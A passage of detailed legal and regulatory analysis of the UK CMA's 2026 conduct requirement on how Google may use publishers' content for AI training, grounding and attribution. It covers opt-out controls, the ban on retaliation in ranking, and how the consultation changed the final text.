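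The CMA has the stronger case in principle, as long as the rule concerns material that Google gets through search. Google's power over publishers comes from search even when it uses their material elsewhere. Suppose the developer of a rival assistant cannot obtain a newspaper's archive without permission, but Google can because the newspaper would lose too much search traffic if it blocked Googlebot. Google's power in search then gives it an advantage in the market for assistants. The CMA said that its concern about products outside search focused on Google's ability to benefit from its search position in this way. Google's objection would be much stronger if the CMA tried to regulate aspects of Gemini that had nothing to do with search.

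The case for applying the requirement to Gemini has a factual weakness, because websites could already use Google-Extended to refuse these uses and, according to Google, keep their ranking. Publishers could therefore appear in search without accepting use of their content in Gemini, at least where the setting applied. Google argued that Google-Extended already solved the problem.

The CMA answered that publishers could not tell which products Google-Extended covered, so they could not be sure what they had refused. It also relied on the Act's reference to "preventing" conduct, which suggests that the CMA can act before a firm does something as well as after. Google-Extended was voluntary, so Google could have narrowed or withdrawn it. While the requirement lasts, Google has a duty to provide the setting.

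These answers are reasonable, but they support a precaution more than a finding that Google was tying Gemini to search. Gemini and search are clearly two products, but the evidence of a tie is weaker than it is for AI Overviews. The evidence of a tie is strong for AI Overviews, but the CMA needs the Explanatory Notes to show that there are two products.

### Attribution and the other information duties

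The CMA placed paragraphs 6 to 8 under section 20(2)(c), which covers information about the designated activity. Most of these duties clearly fall within that provision. For example, figures on how often people see and click a publisher's content in AI Overviews are information about search, and Google gives them to publishers, who are users. An explanation of what each control does also fits section 20(2)(e), because a publisher needs it to make an informed decision about an option.

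Paragraph 8(a) fits less well. It obliges Google to take reasonable steps to attribute Search Content clearly and accurately in AI answers, and to give readers a clear means of reaching it. This affects what people see when they search, but in the Notice the CMA describes the purpose of paragraphs 6 to 8 as giving information "to publishers", including information on how Google attributes their content. A link to the magazine beneath an AI Overview shows readers where the answer came from, but gives the magazine very little information unless someone there runs the same search.

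The statute is wider than the CMA's description of it. Section 20(2)(c) refers to information for "users or potential users", and people who search are users on any definition. The name of a source is arguably information about the service, because it shows how Google produced the answer. The CMA also said in its decision that attribution would help readers to identify and understand the sources of an AI answer. If the CMA had named readers as well as publishers in the Notice, the attribution requirement would fit section 20(2)(c) fairly well.

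Even then, the duty to provide a way to reach the source goes slightly beyond giving information, because a link's value to the publisher is the visit that may follow. The CMA could reply that information is not "accessible", as the statute requires, if a reader has to search for the source page. That seems a fair reply for a simple link. It would be harder to use section 20(2)(c) to dictate the link's size or position, and the CMA did not try to do so.

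Paragraph 6 raises a similar question, because it requires Google to explain how it uses Search Content to train and ground its broader AI services. Section 20(2)(c) covers information about the designated activity, which does not include Gemini, so Google could argue that the section does not cover an explanation of Gemini's training. The CMA implicitly answers this by describing the required explanation as information about what happens to content that Google collected for search. A publisher deciding whether to admit a search crawler would want to know everything Google will use the copies for. The trust and transparency objective supports the CMA's view, because it expressly includes the terms on which a firm provides its service.

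These weaknesses affect less of the requirement than a failure of the tying argument would. If a court removed Google's duty to attribute sources, publishers would keep their right to withhold content but lose some assurance about how Google treats the content they leave in.

### Copyright

The CMA based the requirement on Google's power in search. Many publishers see the dispute as one about copyright, which gives the owner of a work the right to control copying, but the CMA did not decide whether Google needs a copyright licence to use web pages in AI. Publishers and Google both objected to how the CMA separated the two issues, for opposite reasons.

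According to the CMA, DMG Media, the Music Publishers Association and others argued that Google should need explicit consent before it uses Search Content for generative AI. Corint Media, which manages rights for press publishers and broadcasters, and Movement for an Open Web added that publishers had historically allowed crawling only so that Google could display and link to their pages. On this view, an opt-out sets the wrong default, because it lets Google use the content of publishers who never agreed to that use but have not opted out.

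Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who also responded to the consultation, doubted that an opt-out would work at all and proposed mandatory licensing. They pointed to the EU's Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which let publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, and argued that Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right. The EU experience is a useful warning, because a right to refuse does little for a publisher that cannot realistically use it. But an opt-in rule might not solve the problem of unequal bargaining power either, since Google could ask for consent on terms that most publishers felt unable to refuse.

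Google and some of its defenders thought the CMA was going too far. Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) warned of two tiers of obligations in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. As the CMA summarises their argument, Google would need effective consent to use publishers' content for grounding, while other AI developers would have to follow only general copyright law. Google likewise said the CMA risked placing it under heavier restrictions than "its close AI rivals".

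This unequal treatment is built into the Act. Conduct requirements apply only to designated firms, and firms are designated because they have power their rivals lack. If a publisher can block an AI company's crawler without leaving Google Search, that company does not have the same hold over the publisher as Google does. The objection to unequal treatment is stronger for the Gemini assistant, where Google competes with companies such as OpenAI without having SMS. Even there, the requirement restricts only the use of content that Google gathered for search.

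Google also objected that the CMA's transparency duties would pre-empt the government's decision on how much AI developers should disclose about the material they use, which the government was already considering. It noted that, under the CMA's own principles for choosing its work, a change in government policy could be an alternative to CMA action. It also objected to the word "consent" in the draft Interpretative Notes, arguing that consent was not a settled idea in copyright law and in any case fell outside the Act. The CMA does not use the word in the final Notice and refers instead to publishers "withholding" content.

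The CMA gave both sides the same answer. It said that the requirement dealt with problems arising from Google's strategic market status (SMS) in search, that the duty to provide controls was "independent of policy on copyright", and that the government's work on creators' control over their content was separate. It promised to keep the requirement under review so that the requirement and the government's work did not produce inconsistent outcomes.

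This is convincing as a statement about legal form. The Notice does not give Google a licence or a defence to an infringement claim, so a publisher that leaves its content available for AI should keep whatever copyright claim it had before. There is still some risk in practice, because Google might argue in a later case that a publisher who knew about the control and did not use it had implicitly given permission, and the requirement does not settle that argument.

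The definition of a publisher also shows how separate the two systems are. The right to withhold content belongs to whoever makes it available on the web, even if someone else owns the copyright. A photographer can use the controls for pictures on her own site, but if a newspaper licenses one of her pictures and puts it on its site, the newspaper decides whether to withhold it. The British Copyright Council told its members that the decision was confined to news publishers and did not apply to film, books, games, design or photography, but the Notice contains no such limit.

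The claim of independence is less convincing as an account of the economics. Magali Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, examines the problem in a working paper on the requirement. According to *New working paper* (2026), a summary by CREATe, the research centre where she is deputy director, Eben considers whether competition authorities are working "in the shadow of copyright" when they try to change how publishers and technology companies bargain before anyone knows exactly what rights each side has. She also questions whether competition law can solve what is basically a problem of sustaining online content and news.

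Her first point is important for any negotiation that follows. If copyright law requires Google to have a licence for AI uses, a publisher can threaten to sue as well as to withdraw its pages. If it does not, withdrawal under the CMA's requirement may be the publisher's only source of pressure. The value of the control could therefore depend heavily on whether Google needs a licence, which the CMA left open.

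The government had not answered that question when the CMA made its decision. It raised the possibility of "legal transparency duties" in a progress statement published under the Data (Use and Access) Act on 15 December 2025, as Google noted in its response. In June 2026 the CMA still described the government's policy work as "ongoing". If ministers introduce general disclosure duties, Google will have to follow them alongside paragraph 6 of the Notice, and the CMA may need to vary that paragraph to keep it consistent with them.

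## What the requirement obliges Google to do

The binding text of the requirement fills less than three pages of the CMA's Notice. Paragraph 1 defines its terms, paragraph 2 sets its territorial scope, and paragraphs 3 to 9 contain Google's duties. The Interpretative Notes go into more detail, but they are only guidance. Google can take a different approach if it can demonstrate to the CMA that it still complies with the Notice, and it must report how far it has followed the Notes. The CMA can update the Notes while the requirement is in force.

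The CMA's view that a site should keep its snippets after opting out appears only in the Notes, as does its acceptance that Google need not remove content from existing models. Publishers would like to rely on the first point and Google on the second, but in a dispute a court would start from the Notice.

### Which users the duties cover

Under paragraph 2, the duties in paragraphs 3 to 8 apply to AI output that Google shows to people and organisations in the UK. The publisher can be anywhere, so a French newspaper can use the requirement to keep its articles out of AI answers that Google shows in London. The requirement does not cover answers that Google shows in Paris, even if the newspaper is British.

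The CMA gave foreign publishers the same rights partly to protect British ones. If only British sites could withhold their content, those that did might lose readers to foreign rivals whose content Google could still use. The CMA also chose a test that Google could apply easily, because it already monitors where its users are. Under the Notes, Google can rely on the location that a person's device reports. The requirement therefore covers a French tourist in London but not a Londoner on holiday in Paris.

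This limit is easier to apply to grounding than to training. Google grounds an answer when somebody asks a question, so it can check the user's location and leave out withheld pages if the user is in the UK. It trains a model beforehand, and the same model may then answer questions in many countries. Google therefore has to either keep withheld content out of the training of any model it uses in the UK, which also changes the answers people get elsewhere, or build a separate model for the UK.

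The CMA noted that Google-Extended already works worldwide, and that Google could choose to comply more broadly to avoid running different systems for different countries. If a publisher opts out of training, the choice will therefore probably have effects outside the UK, but opting out of grounding may apply only within the UK unless Google decides otherwise.

### Controls over training and grounding

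Paragraph 3 obliges Google to provide "effective controls" over four uses of publishers' content: training for AI features in search, grounding for those features, training for Google's broader AI services, and grounding for those services. The Notice does not specify which tool must cover which use. In the Notes, the CMA expects Google to adapt its existing setting, Google-Extended, to cover three of the uses, while grounding in search needs its own control.

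| Use of the content | Control the CMA expects | Detail the Notice requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding AI answers in search | A control for search | By directory, and by page from 3 March 2027 |
| Training models behind AI answers in search | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Grounding broader AI services | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Training models behind broader AI services | Google-Extended | Not specified |

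A publisher can therefore stay in AI Overviews while refusing training by leaving the search control open and blocking Google-Extended. Outside search, it cannot let Google use and cite its pages without also allowing training, because Google-Extended governs both. For example, a recipe site that wants the Gemini assistant to cite it must also let Google train models on its recipes.

Google opposed separate controls for grounding and training outside search. It told the CMA that publishers could "free-ride" by accepting grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not require separate controls, but its reason was different. It had seen no evidence that its concerns outside search called for them. Google's argument would apply equally within search, where the requirement allows publishers to accept grounding and refuse training.

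The definitions in the Notice cover "the models used to generate responses", so Google may still use withheld content to train a model that only ranks pages or interprets queries. A model that both ranks pages and writes answers is harder to classify, but it appears to fall within the binding text because the Notice does not limit the duty to models with a single use. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of fine-tuning for models it uses exclusively to generate AI answers in search, but it also said that it used such models for other tasks, including ranking.

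**Content already in a model.** Under the Notes, Google does not have to remove content that it added to its search models before the publisher opted out. Existing models can keep using what they learned from that content to answer questions, and the CMA set no date by which Google must retire them. But Google should not reuse an old copy to train a new model, because paragraph 3 covers the use of content in training regardless of when Google collected it.

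**Directories and pages.** Paragraph 4, which applies only to grounding in search, requires Google to let publishers withhold a directory, such as everything under /news/, or a single page. The CMA wanted this level of detail because many websites contain some content that publishers could withdraw without serious harm and some that they could not. It said in the Notes that it would reconsider paragraph 4 if the industry adopted a different standard.

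These controls must work "effectively and efficiently". The CMA added the phrase because a control that is hard to use would bring few of the expected benefits and could increase publishers' costs. However, the Notice does not say how quickly Google must act on a publisher's choice. Google had told the CMA that requiring page-level controls to take effect quickly would be disproportionate.

If Google took two days to act on a page-level choice, it could use a breaking news story while reader interest was highest. A publisher could reasonably argue that such a control was not effective. A directory-level control may avoid this problem if it covers each new page as soon as it goes online.

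The Notice treats all AI features in search as a group, so Google does not have to offer separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some publishers told the CMA that they might feel they had to stay in AI Overviews because the feature is prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA accepted that separate switches could work, but thought they might burden Google more and make the choice too complicated for publishers.

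The concern about complexity is fair for a small business with no technical staff, but less convincing for a national newspaper, which already manages different rules for many crawlers. Google could have offered one switch by default and separate switches for publishers that wanted them.

### New AI products and copies from other sources

Paragraph 5 requires Google to update the controls "in an appropriate way" as its AI products change, and forbids it from trying to get around a publisher's choice by acquiring the same content elsewhere.

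In the Notes, the CMA expects Google to extend the controls to new products during development as well as at release. The earlier stage matters because Google may train a model long before the public can use it. The CMA also expects Google to define the controls' scope by what a service does instead of by product name. The definition should include services that use Search Content to produce "a substantial amount of generative output" in response to users' queries.

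The Notice is broader than this definition. It covers every feature in general search that depends on generative AI, whether or not the user has typed a query and however much text the feature generates. If Google added AI summaries to Discover, which suggests articles without a search, the Notice would probably cover those summaries, but a definition based on queries might not. If Google followed the Notes too literally, a publisher could point to the Notice, which is binding.

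The Notice and the Notes also differ on acquiring content from other sources. The Notice says that Google "shall not attempt to circumvent" a publisher's choice by acquiring its content "through other sources", and it lists no exceptions. In the Notes, the CMA says that Google should not, for example, knowingly pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but that it could reasonably acquire the content through open-source datasets if they obtained it legally.

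Many publishers objected that this would let Google ignore their choice. Some pointed out that the legality of datasets Google uses is contested or unclear. The CMA replied that anyone can use open-source datasets and that the requirement focuses on content Google collects by crawling the web.

That reply fits the CMA's reason for intervening, because Google's power in search gives it no special access to a dataset that its rivals can also download. But the exception leaves a gap, because a publisher that has withheld its archive may not know that a dataset contains a copy. The CMA also did not say who must check whether the dataset's creators obtained the copy legally. The exception is much wider if Google only has to avoid datasets it knows to be unlawful than if it has to investigate.

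The binding text gives publishers some room to challenge a broad use of the exception. If Google downloaded a dataset specifically to recover articles that newspapers had withheld, it would be hard to deny that it was trying to circumvent their choice. Google could rely on the exception more safely if it used a large dataset for general training and the withheld articles happened to be in it.

### Explanations of how Google uses content

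Paragraph 6 requires Google to explain the controls and its uses of Search Content. These explanations must be clear, comprehensible and as user-friendly as possible. Under the Notes, Google should describe each control's purpose, the content it covers and its main exceptions. It should also publicise the information, keep it up to date and act on feedback from publishers who find it unclear.

This is a duty to publish general information. A publisher can learn how Google selects pages for grounding, but Google does not have to tell it whether a particular article was in a particular model's training data. Google also does not have to give publishers a record of each crawl and its purpose, which some had asked for.

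Google may leave out commercial information if disclosing it "might significantly harm" the company's legitimate business interests. The CMA limited this exception. Google cannot rely only on the fact that it does not currently disclose the information, or that publishers might opt out if they knew it. It must also tell the CMA what it has withheld and why.

Publishers cannot easily dispute an omission they do not know about, so they still have to trust the CMA to challenge weak reasons. The CMA does not have to wait for a complaint, however, because its *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) requires Google to list these omissions in each compliance report.

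### Figures on readers' engagement

Paragraph 7 requires Google to give publishers "clear and detailed metrics" on how people engage with their content in AI features within search. The Notice does not list the metrics, but the Notes mention three: impressions (how often Google displays a publisher's content in an AI feature), clicks (visits from links in those features) and the click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions).

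Google should report these figures separately from ordinary search results, but it may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA's short guide for publishers confirms this. Google had argued that people increasingly move between the two features during the same search and that combined figures would be more stable.

A combined click rate can be misleading. Suppose readers click on 2% of a site's impressions in AI Overviews and 0.5% in AI Mode. In the first month, the site has 9,000 impressions in AI Overviews and 1,000 in AI Mode, which produce 185 clicks and a combined rate of 1.85%. In the second month, it has 5,000 in each, which produce 125 clicks and a combined rate of 1.25%. The combined rate has fallen by about a third, although the rate for each feature is unchanged.

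A site that saw this fall might rewrite its headlines when the real cause was people moving to AI Mode. The combined figure is more useful for deciding whether to opt out, because that choice also covers both features. The lack of separate figures does more harm to publishers who want to improve their performance in one feature or negotiate its value with Google.

Google must also give publishers a way to identify visits that come from AI features. A newspaper can then use its own analytics to see whether those visitors read several articles or subscribe. The CMA preferred this to making Google score the quality of clicks, because publishers would trust their own measurements more and a new metric would burden Google more.

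Publishers can't determine from these figures how many visitors they would have had without the AI answer. A site might receive 200 clicks from an AI Overview but lose 500 from the ordinary listing below it. To estimate the loss, a publisher could withhold one directory from AI answers, leave a similar one available, and compare the change in traffic to each. The test would be rough, but the directory-level control would make it easier than it was when refusing AI answers also meant losing snippets.

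### Attribution

Paragraph 8 requires Google only to take "reasonable steps" to credit sources in AI answers and give readers a way to reach them. The same sentence requires Google to take account of users' experience and "design aesthetics and source diversity". This gives the company considerable freedom over how links look and where they appear.

Google does not have to show every page that influenced an answer. The CMA removed a draft reference to sources that make a "significant contribution", partly because it recognised that identifying them was technically difficult. Google had warned that the wording might require it to display dozens of irrelevant sources.

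A breach would therefore be easiest to prove when the failure is obvious, such as when an answer credits one newspaper's investigation to another or gives readers no link at all. It would be much harder to prove if the complaint were that a link was too small, or that Google credited three sources when it had used five.

Google must also explain how it chooses which sources to credit, how it monitors the accuracy of those credits, and how publishers can identify mistakes. Its explanation of how it keeps AI answers factual should cover how it deals with errors. But the CMA did not require a dedicated complaints process for attribution, because it thought one would be too onerous given the several billion websites in Google's index. If Google does not correct a mistake, the publisher's main remedy is to withhold the affected page.

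### The ban on retaliation

Many publishers will use the controls only if they believe this will not hurt their place in ordinary search. In *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, an unnamed publisher told the CMA that it was "extremely unlikely to adopt any controls" without a guarantee of this.

Under paragraph 9, Google must not "seek to prevent" publishers from using the controls or "penalise" those that do. The paragraph's example of a penalty is ranking withheld content lower, or otherwise disadvantaging it, in search results outside the AI features. Since this is only an example, the ban might also cover other penalties, such as worse terms for a publisher that advertises with Google, though the Notes discuss only ranking and presentation.

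Paragraph 2 does not restrict this duty to users in the UK. The CMA recognised that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries. Google would breach paragraph 9 if it lowered a British newspaper's ranking in France because the newspaper had opted out in the UK.

Google may still try to persuade publishers not to opt out. Under the Notes, it can promote the benefits of appearing in AI answers and negotiate an agreement about a publisher's use of the controls, so it could pay a newspaper to leave its content available. It could not offer a better position in ordinary search results as part of the deal, because that would put publishers that had opted out at a disadvantage.

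In the Notes, the CMA interprets the ban mainly in terms of Google's purpose. Google should not have ranking signals "whose purpose is to downrank" withheld content because of the publisher's choice, or change how that content looks in order to reduce clicks. The January draft had prohibited any difference in presentation based on that choice, whatever its purpose. The CMA also accepts that Google may not be able to control every "second order" effect on its ranking system.

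Google said that if a publisher withholds its pages from fine-tuning, the resulting model may become worse at judging how relevant those pages are. If Google also uses that model for ranking, the pages could fall in the search results even if Google did not intend to punish the publisher. The CMA thought that Google could mitigate this risk.

The unnamed publisher called Google's intentions "entirely unverifiable". It feared that Google could introduce a signal that appeared unrelated to the controls but lowered the ranking of sites that used them. It wanted the CMA to state simply that using the controls could not affect ranking, and to enforce this with independent audits and tests of the results.

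The publisher was responding to the January draft, which used the word "purpose" in the binding text. The final Notice does not, but whether Google is "seeking" to prevent something or "penalising" somebody for it still depends largely on why Google acted, so the objection remains strong. A publisher can see that its pages have fallen but not why, and Google can give an acceptable reason for almost any change. Google (2026) describes its ranking systems as designed to show "the most relevant, highest-quality results", and a change that harmed sites that had opted out could easily fit that description.

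The publisher's alternative, a rule that opting out can never affect ranking, would make Google responsible for indirect effects that it might not be able to predict or separate from thousands of other influences. But the CMA could have required Google only to test for such effects and correct those it found.

Once the page-level control is available, publishers can do some testing themselves. A publisher with many similar pages could opt a random half of them out of AI search and compare how the two groups rank. A consistent gap would be good evidence that the control affected ranking. It would give the CMA a reason to demand internal documents, although it would not reveal Google's purpose. The test would miss a penalty that Google applied to the whole site, because both groups would fall together.

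### What the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement adds

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after the Publisher Conduct Requirement, the CMA imposed the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement on Google. It covers how Google ranks ordinary search results, but one provision concerns publishers that opt out. Under paragraph 4(a)(iii), Google "shall not take into account whether or not a publisher" has withheld its content from AI features in search or from Google services outside search.

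| | Publisher rule, paragraph 9 | Fair ranking rule, paragraph 4(a)(iii) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct it bans | Trying to prevent, or penalising, use of the controls | Considering an opt-out when ranking results |
| Does Google's purpose matter? | Yes, according to the Notes | No |
| Where it applies in search | Outside AI features | Outside and within AI features |
| Users it covers | Users in any country | Users in the UK |
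| Takes effect | 3 December 2026 | 17 December 2026 |

Suppose Google's engineers noticed that sites opting out are more likely to have paywalls, and used the opt-out to predict which results would frustrate users. Their purpose would be to improve search, so paragraph 9 might not apply. The fair ranking rule would still prohibit this, because Google would be taking the opt-out into account.

The fair ranking rule should also be easier to enforce than paragraph 9, which may require the CMA to work out why Google made a change. Under the fair ranking rule, the CMA can ask whether the ranking system uses information about opt-outs, which engineers can check. Publishers cannot check this themselves, so they depend on the CMA to examine Google's systems.

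Neither rule clearly prohibits indirect effects. If a ranking system has no information about opt-outs, but sites that opt out rank lower because they score badly on something else, Google has not obviously taken their choice into account. That would change if Google deliberately chose the other measure as a substitute for opt-out status. Publishers could also argue that the measure was not one of the "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" that the fair ranking rule requires. The CMA declined to define "objective" in its decision on that rule, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), because it considered the ordinary meaning clear enough.

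Other parts of the fair ranking rule may help to reveal indirect effects. Google must publish information about important ranking changes at least 30 business days ahead if publishers can do something to avoid or reduce the effect, and at least 15 business days ahead for other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers give feedback within 30 business days of a change taking full effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

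This process is for problems that affect a market. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* exclude complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. The process could help if many news sites that had opted out all fell in the search rankings after the same update, but a single newspaper with the same suspicion would have to take it directly to the CMA.

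### Example: a newspaper withholds its news but not its recipes

Suppose a British newspaper keeps its news under /news/ and its recipes under /recipes/. Its news sells subscriptions, while its recipes mainly attract new readers through search. In mid-December 2026, it withholds the news directory from AI answers in search. It also uses Google-Extended to stop Google from training on its news or using it for grounding outside search. It leaves the recipes available for every use.

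A newspaper might opt its news articles out of Google's AI search features but not its recipes. If a reader in London searches for news of a rail strike, Google may still show an AI Overview, but it cannot use the newspaper's article to write or check the overview. The overview may contain the same facts if other publishers have reported them. The newspaper's ordinary link should still appear with its snippet, and Google must not rank it lower because of the opt-out. If the reader then searches for lentil soup, Google may use the newspaper's recipe in the answer and must take reasonable steps to credit it.

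From 17 December, the fair ranking rule also protects the newspaper's recipes inside AI answers. If the newspaper withholds its news, Google cannot use that as a reason to place its soup recipe below other sources in an AI Overview. Paragraph 9 might not prevent such a demotion, because its example concerns results outside the AI features.

If a reader in Paris searches for the same rail strike, the requirement does not stop Google from using the newspaper's article in an AI Overview. Google could apply the newspaper's choice worldwide, but it does not have to. It still cannot lower the newspaper's ordinary listing in Paris to punish it for opting out in the UK.

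**Earlier training data** can stay in models Google has already trained. If Google trained a search model on ten years of the newspaper's articles before the opt-out, it can keep using that model. But it should leave those articles out when it trains a new model for answers in the UK, even if it still has copies. Google can use the recipes to train both models.

The requirement is least clear about copies on other websites. Google should not pay another company to copy the news directory. According to the Notes, it may use a copy of an article in an open-source dataset if the dataset's creators obtained the article legally.

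But the newspaper may have licensed the article to a news portal that has not opted out. The portal also counts as a publisher, and Google collects its copy through ordinary crawling. The Notes do not cover this case. Google could probably use the portal's copy to ground an answer, because ordinary crawling is not obviously an attempt to circumvent the newspaper's choice. To prevent this, the newspaper should require the portal, in the licence, to withhold the article too.

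If a website copies a newspaper's article without permission, the requirement does not clearly oblige Google to recognise the text and apply the newspaper's choice to it. The definition of a publisher is wide enough to include that website, even though it has no right to the article. The newspaper could ask the website to remove the copy or rely on copyright law.

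## How the consultation changed the proposal

The Act obliges the CMA to consult publicly before it imposes a conduct requirement. UK courts also expect a public body to consult while it can still change its plans, and to consider the replies conscientiously. After consulting, the CMA reversed its position on whether publishers could keep their content out of the fine-tuning of search models. It also rewrote several other duties, some to publishers' advantage and some to Google's.

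### From the January draft to the June decision

The CMA published its draft on 28 January 2026, seven months after its roadmap of possible measures for Google's search business. *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (CMA, 2026) lists publisher content as one of four areas the CMA had prioritised. The CMA included the full binding text and Interpretative Notes so people could comment on the exact wording. It also asked for evidence on unsettled points, such as whether Google should report separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

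In February the CMA held online roundtables on each of its proposed rules. The CMA's *Search SMS* (2026), a note of the publisher meeting on 11 February, records that 43 businesses, ten trade associations and one academic institution attended. A few publishers said they found it hard to engage with Google's arguments about fine-tuning because they knew so little about how its systems worked. This limited what the consultation could achieve. Publishers could describe the harm to their businesses in detail, but the CMA depended heavily on Google to learn what Google could feasibly build.

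Most publishers and their trade bodies wanted a stricter rule. Foxglove, a UK non-profit, wrote that publishers had "no meaningful choice" about letting Google use their content in AI Overviews. The European Publishers Council, which had already complained about Google to the European Commission, thought the CMA's rules could become an international reference point. KGI (2026) expected the January package as a whole to do little for competition in search, so it called the publisher rule "an important tool" for dealing with the effects of Google's power.

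Critics of intervention focused on its drawbacks. Chamber of Progress' *Submission on Google's general search services* (2026) assessed the proposals on proportionality, consumer benefit and "dynamic competition". The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, warned that any loss of quality in AI search would conflict with the government's instruction to the CMA to support economic growth. It added that Google might have to run two conflicting systems if ministers later chose a different kind of opt-out for copyright.

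In its reply, published on 18 March, Google supported the goal of giving publishers choice and control, and announced that it was developing a way for websites to opt out of AI features in search. Google had told the CMA before the draft came out that a control over grounding in search was technically feasible. The argument was therefore mostly about how far the control should reach and what should come with it.

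The CMA continued to discuss the proposal with Google after the written responses arrived, and Google made concessions on fine-tuning and page-level controls. On 19 May, two weeks before the decision, Google announced further changes to search, including AI agents. The CMA did not delay its decision but promised to monitor the changes.

### The main changes to the text

In the table, "Notes" marks points that the CMA put only in the Interpretative Notes.

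| Subject | January draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training models behind AI answers in search | No control | Control required; training includes fine-tuning (Notes) |
| Page-level control over grounding in search | Expected (Notes) | Required from 3 March 2027 |
| Attribution | Content "sufficiently attributed" | Content attributed "clearly, accurately", with "a clear means to access" it |
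| Factuality of AI answers | Explanation of Google's methods, plus metrics (Notes) | Explanation of Google's methods |
| Scope of each control | General definition and a list of products (Notes) | General definition (Notes) |
| Territorial scope | Publishers whose content is available to UK users of Google search | AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is |
| Retaliation | No ranking signals meant to demote withheld content, and no difference in its presentation | No attempt to prevent or penalise use of the controls, in any country |

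### Fine-tuning of search models

The CMA's January draft would have let publishers withhold content from grounding in search, and from both training and grounding outside search. Google-Extended already let them opt out of training for the Gemini foundation models, so the main use they still couldn't refuse was fine-tuning for search.

Many respondents, including DMG Media, the Financial Times and the Guardian Media Group, asked the CMA to close the gap. They feared that if a publisher refused grounding, Google could fine-tune a model on the same pages instead. They also said that their content was valuable for fine-tuning, so being able to refuse this use would strengthen their position in negotiations with Google.

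The fear of substitution is more convincing for content that changes little from year to year. Google had told the CMA that a model relying only on its training would often be out of date and prone to making things up. Fine-tuning would therefore be a poor replacement for looking up this morning's report of a rail strike, but it might work better for a guide to replacing a boiler. The argument about negotiation does not depend on substitution, because a publisher has something to withhold if Google gains anything by fine-tuning a model on the publisher's pages.

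Google replied that an opt-out could harm publishers' rankings. It called the distinction between "generative" and "ranking" models a false dichotomy, because a model can be put to new uses over time. It said it would probably have to build and maintain duplicate models to keep the two apart. DMG Media and the Guardian Media Group argued that the two kinds of system were already distinct and could stay separate without much technical difficulty. Neither had inside knowledge of Google's systems, so the CMA could not have settled the point on their claims alone.

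Google later made the decision much easier by confirming to the CMA that, if a publisher withheld content through Google-Extended, it could feasibly exclude that content from future fine-tuning of the models it uses only to generate AI answers in search. It said it did not expect to need an additional control. If Google could do this for some models with its existing setting, the case for leaving fine-tuning out altogether was weak.

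The CMA then added training of search models to the binding text and stated in the Notes that training includes fine-tuning. It decided that fine-tuning was an important use of publishers' content in its own right and accepted the arguments about substitution and bargaining. It also thought that Google could reduce the risk to rankings and that the benefits would exceed the costs in any case.

The CMA went further than Google had offered, because it did not limit the duty to models that only write AI answers.

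### Page-level control

The January draft of the binding text required "effective controls" but did not mention directories or pages. The CMA mentioned those only in the draft Notes, so Google could have argued that a control for whole directories was effective enough.

The Financial Times, the News Media Association and the ticket seller Trainline were among those who said that page-level control would help publishers negotiate terms with Google. Others wanted it so they could express their preferences more precisely. The Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association thought page-level control was technically feasible because Google could add a tag to a page's code, as it already does for other controls.

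Google objected that it would have to crawl pages constantly to keep up with publishers' choices, at a cost to both. It also predicted a fragmented and inconsistent experience for users. In later discussions it accepted that page-level controls within search were feasible, but said it needed nine months to introduce them. It warned that both it and publishers would be harmed if the industry settled on a different standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on a common way for websites to state their preferences about AI.

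The CMA had seen no evidence that page-level control would require more crawling, and noted that Google already offered similarly precise controls elsewhere. It also expected more publishers to use such a control, which would give Google a stronger incentive to ensure publishers benefited from taking part. For these reasons, the CMA moved the duty into the binding text, which also allowed it to set a separate start date.

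The CMA gave Google the nine months it had asked for. The Financial Times, the News Media Alliance and the News Media Association had argued that even six months was too long, since Google could build on systems it already had. Their argument was fair for the basic control, which Google expected to begin launching in June. For page-level control, the CMA had only Google's own estimate of the engineering work.

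In January the CMA had also suggested that Google might need to let publishers quickly block a single page from AI answers through Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners. A tag in a page's code may take longer to work, because Google has to crawl the page again before it reads the tag. Google objected to fast-acting controls, and the CMA's final text does not mention Search Console as a way to block pages.

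### Attribution

The January draft required Google to take reasonable steps to ensure that AI answers "sufficiently" attributed the content they used. Many respondents, including the BBC, DMG Media and the Financial Times, wanted the CMA to be more specific. Some asked it to replace "sufficient" with "prominent", and others wanted a minimum standard. At the February roundtable, one publisher asked for blue links within AI Overviews. Another said its brand had appeared beside an incorrect summary of its own product review.

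Google opposed any duty to attribute. It said it already had an incentive to credit sources, and that the opt-out would strengthen it because dissatisfied publishers could leave. It also argued that the draft might make AI answers worse for users and reduce clicks to publishers.

The CMA agreed that "sufficient" was ambiguous but still considered the duty necessary, because publishers needed to be confident about attribution before they could make a real choice about leaving their content in AI answers. It therefore moved some of the detail from the draft Notes into the binding text, which now requires clear and accurate attribution and a way for readers to reach the source. It declined to prescribe a design, because people can reasonably disagree about the best one and a fixed design could hinder innovation.

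The new wording makes accuracy an explicit part of the duty, which helps publishers whose work Google credits to someone else. It does less for publishers who wanted their names and links to be easier to see. In January the CMA said that sufficient attribution concerned prominence as well as accuracy, and the draft Notes required Google to explain how it made sources "sufficiently prominent". Neither the final Notice nor the final Notes mention prominence.

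Another change favours Google. In the draft Notes, the CMA listed users' experience, design aesthetics and source diversity as factors it expected to consider when judging compliance. The CMA has now made these factors part of the duty itself in its Notice, so Google can rely on them in a dispute.

### Cuts to the information duties

In the draft Notes, the CMA expected Google to publish metrics on factuality that would help publishers decide whether to stay in AI answers. Google said the metrics would be useless to publishers and would mainly help people trying to manipulate its systems. The CMA dropped the expectation because of the risk to Google's competitive position. It also reasoned that people could not compare AI services if only one published figures, and it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less accurate than those of comparable services.

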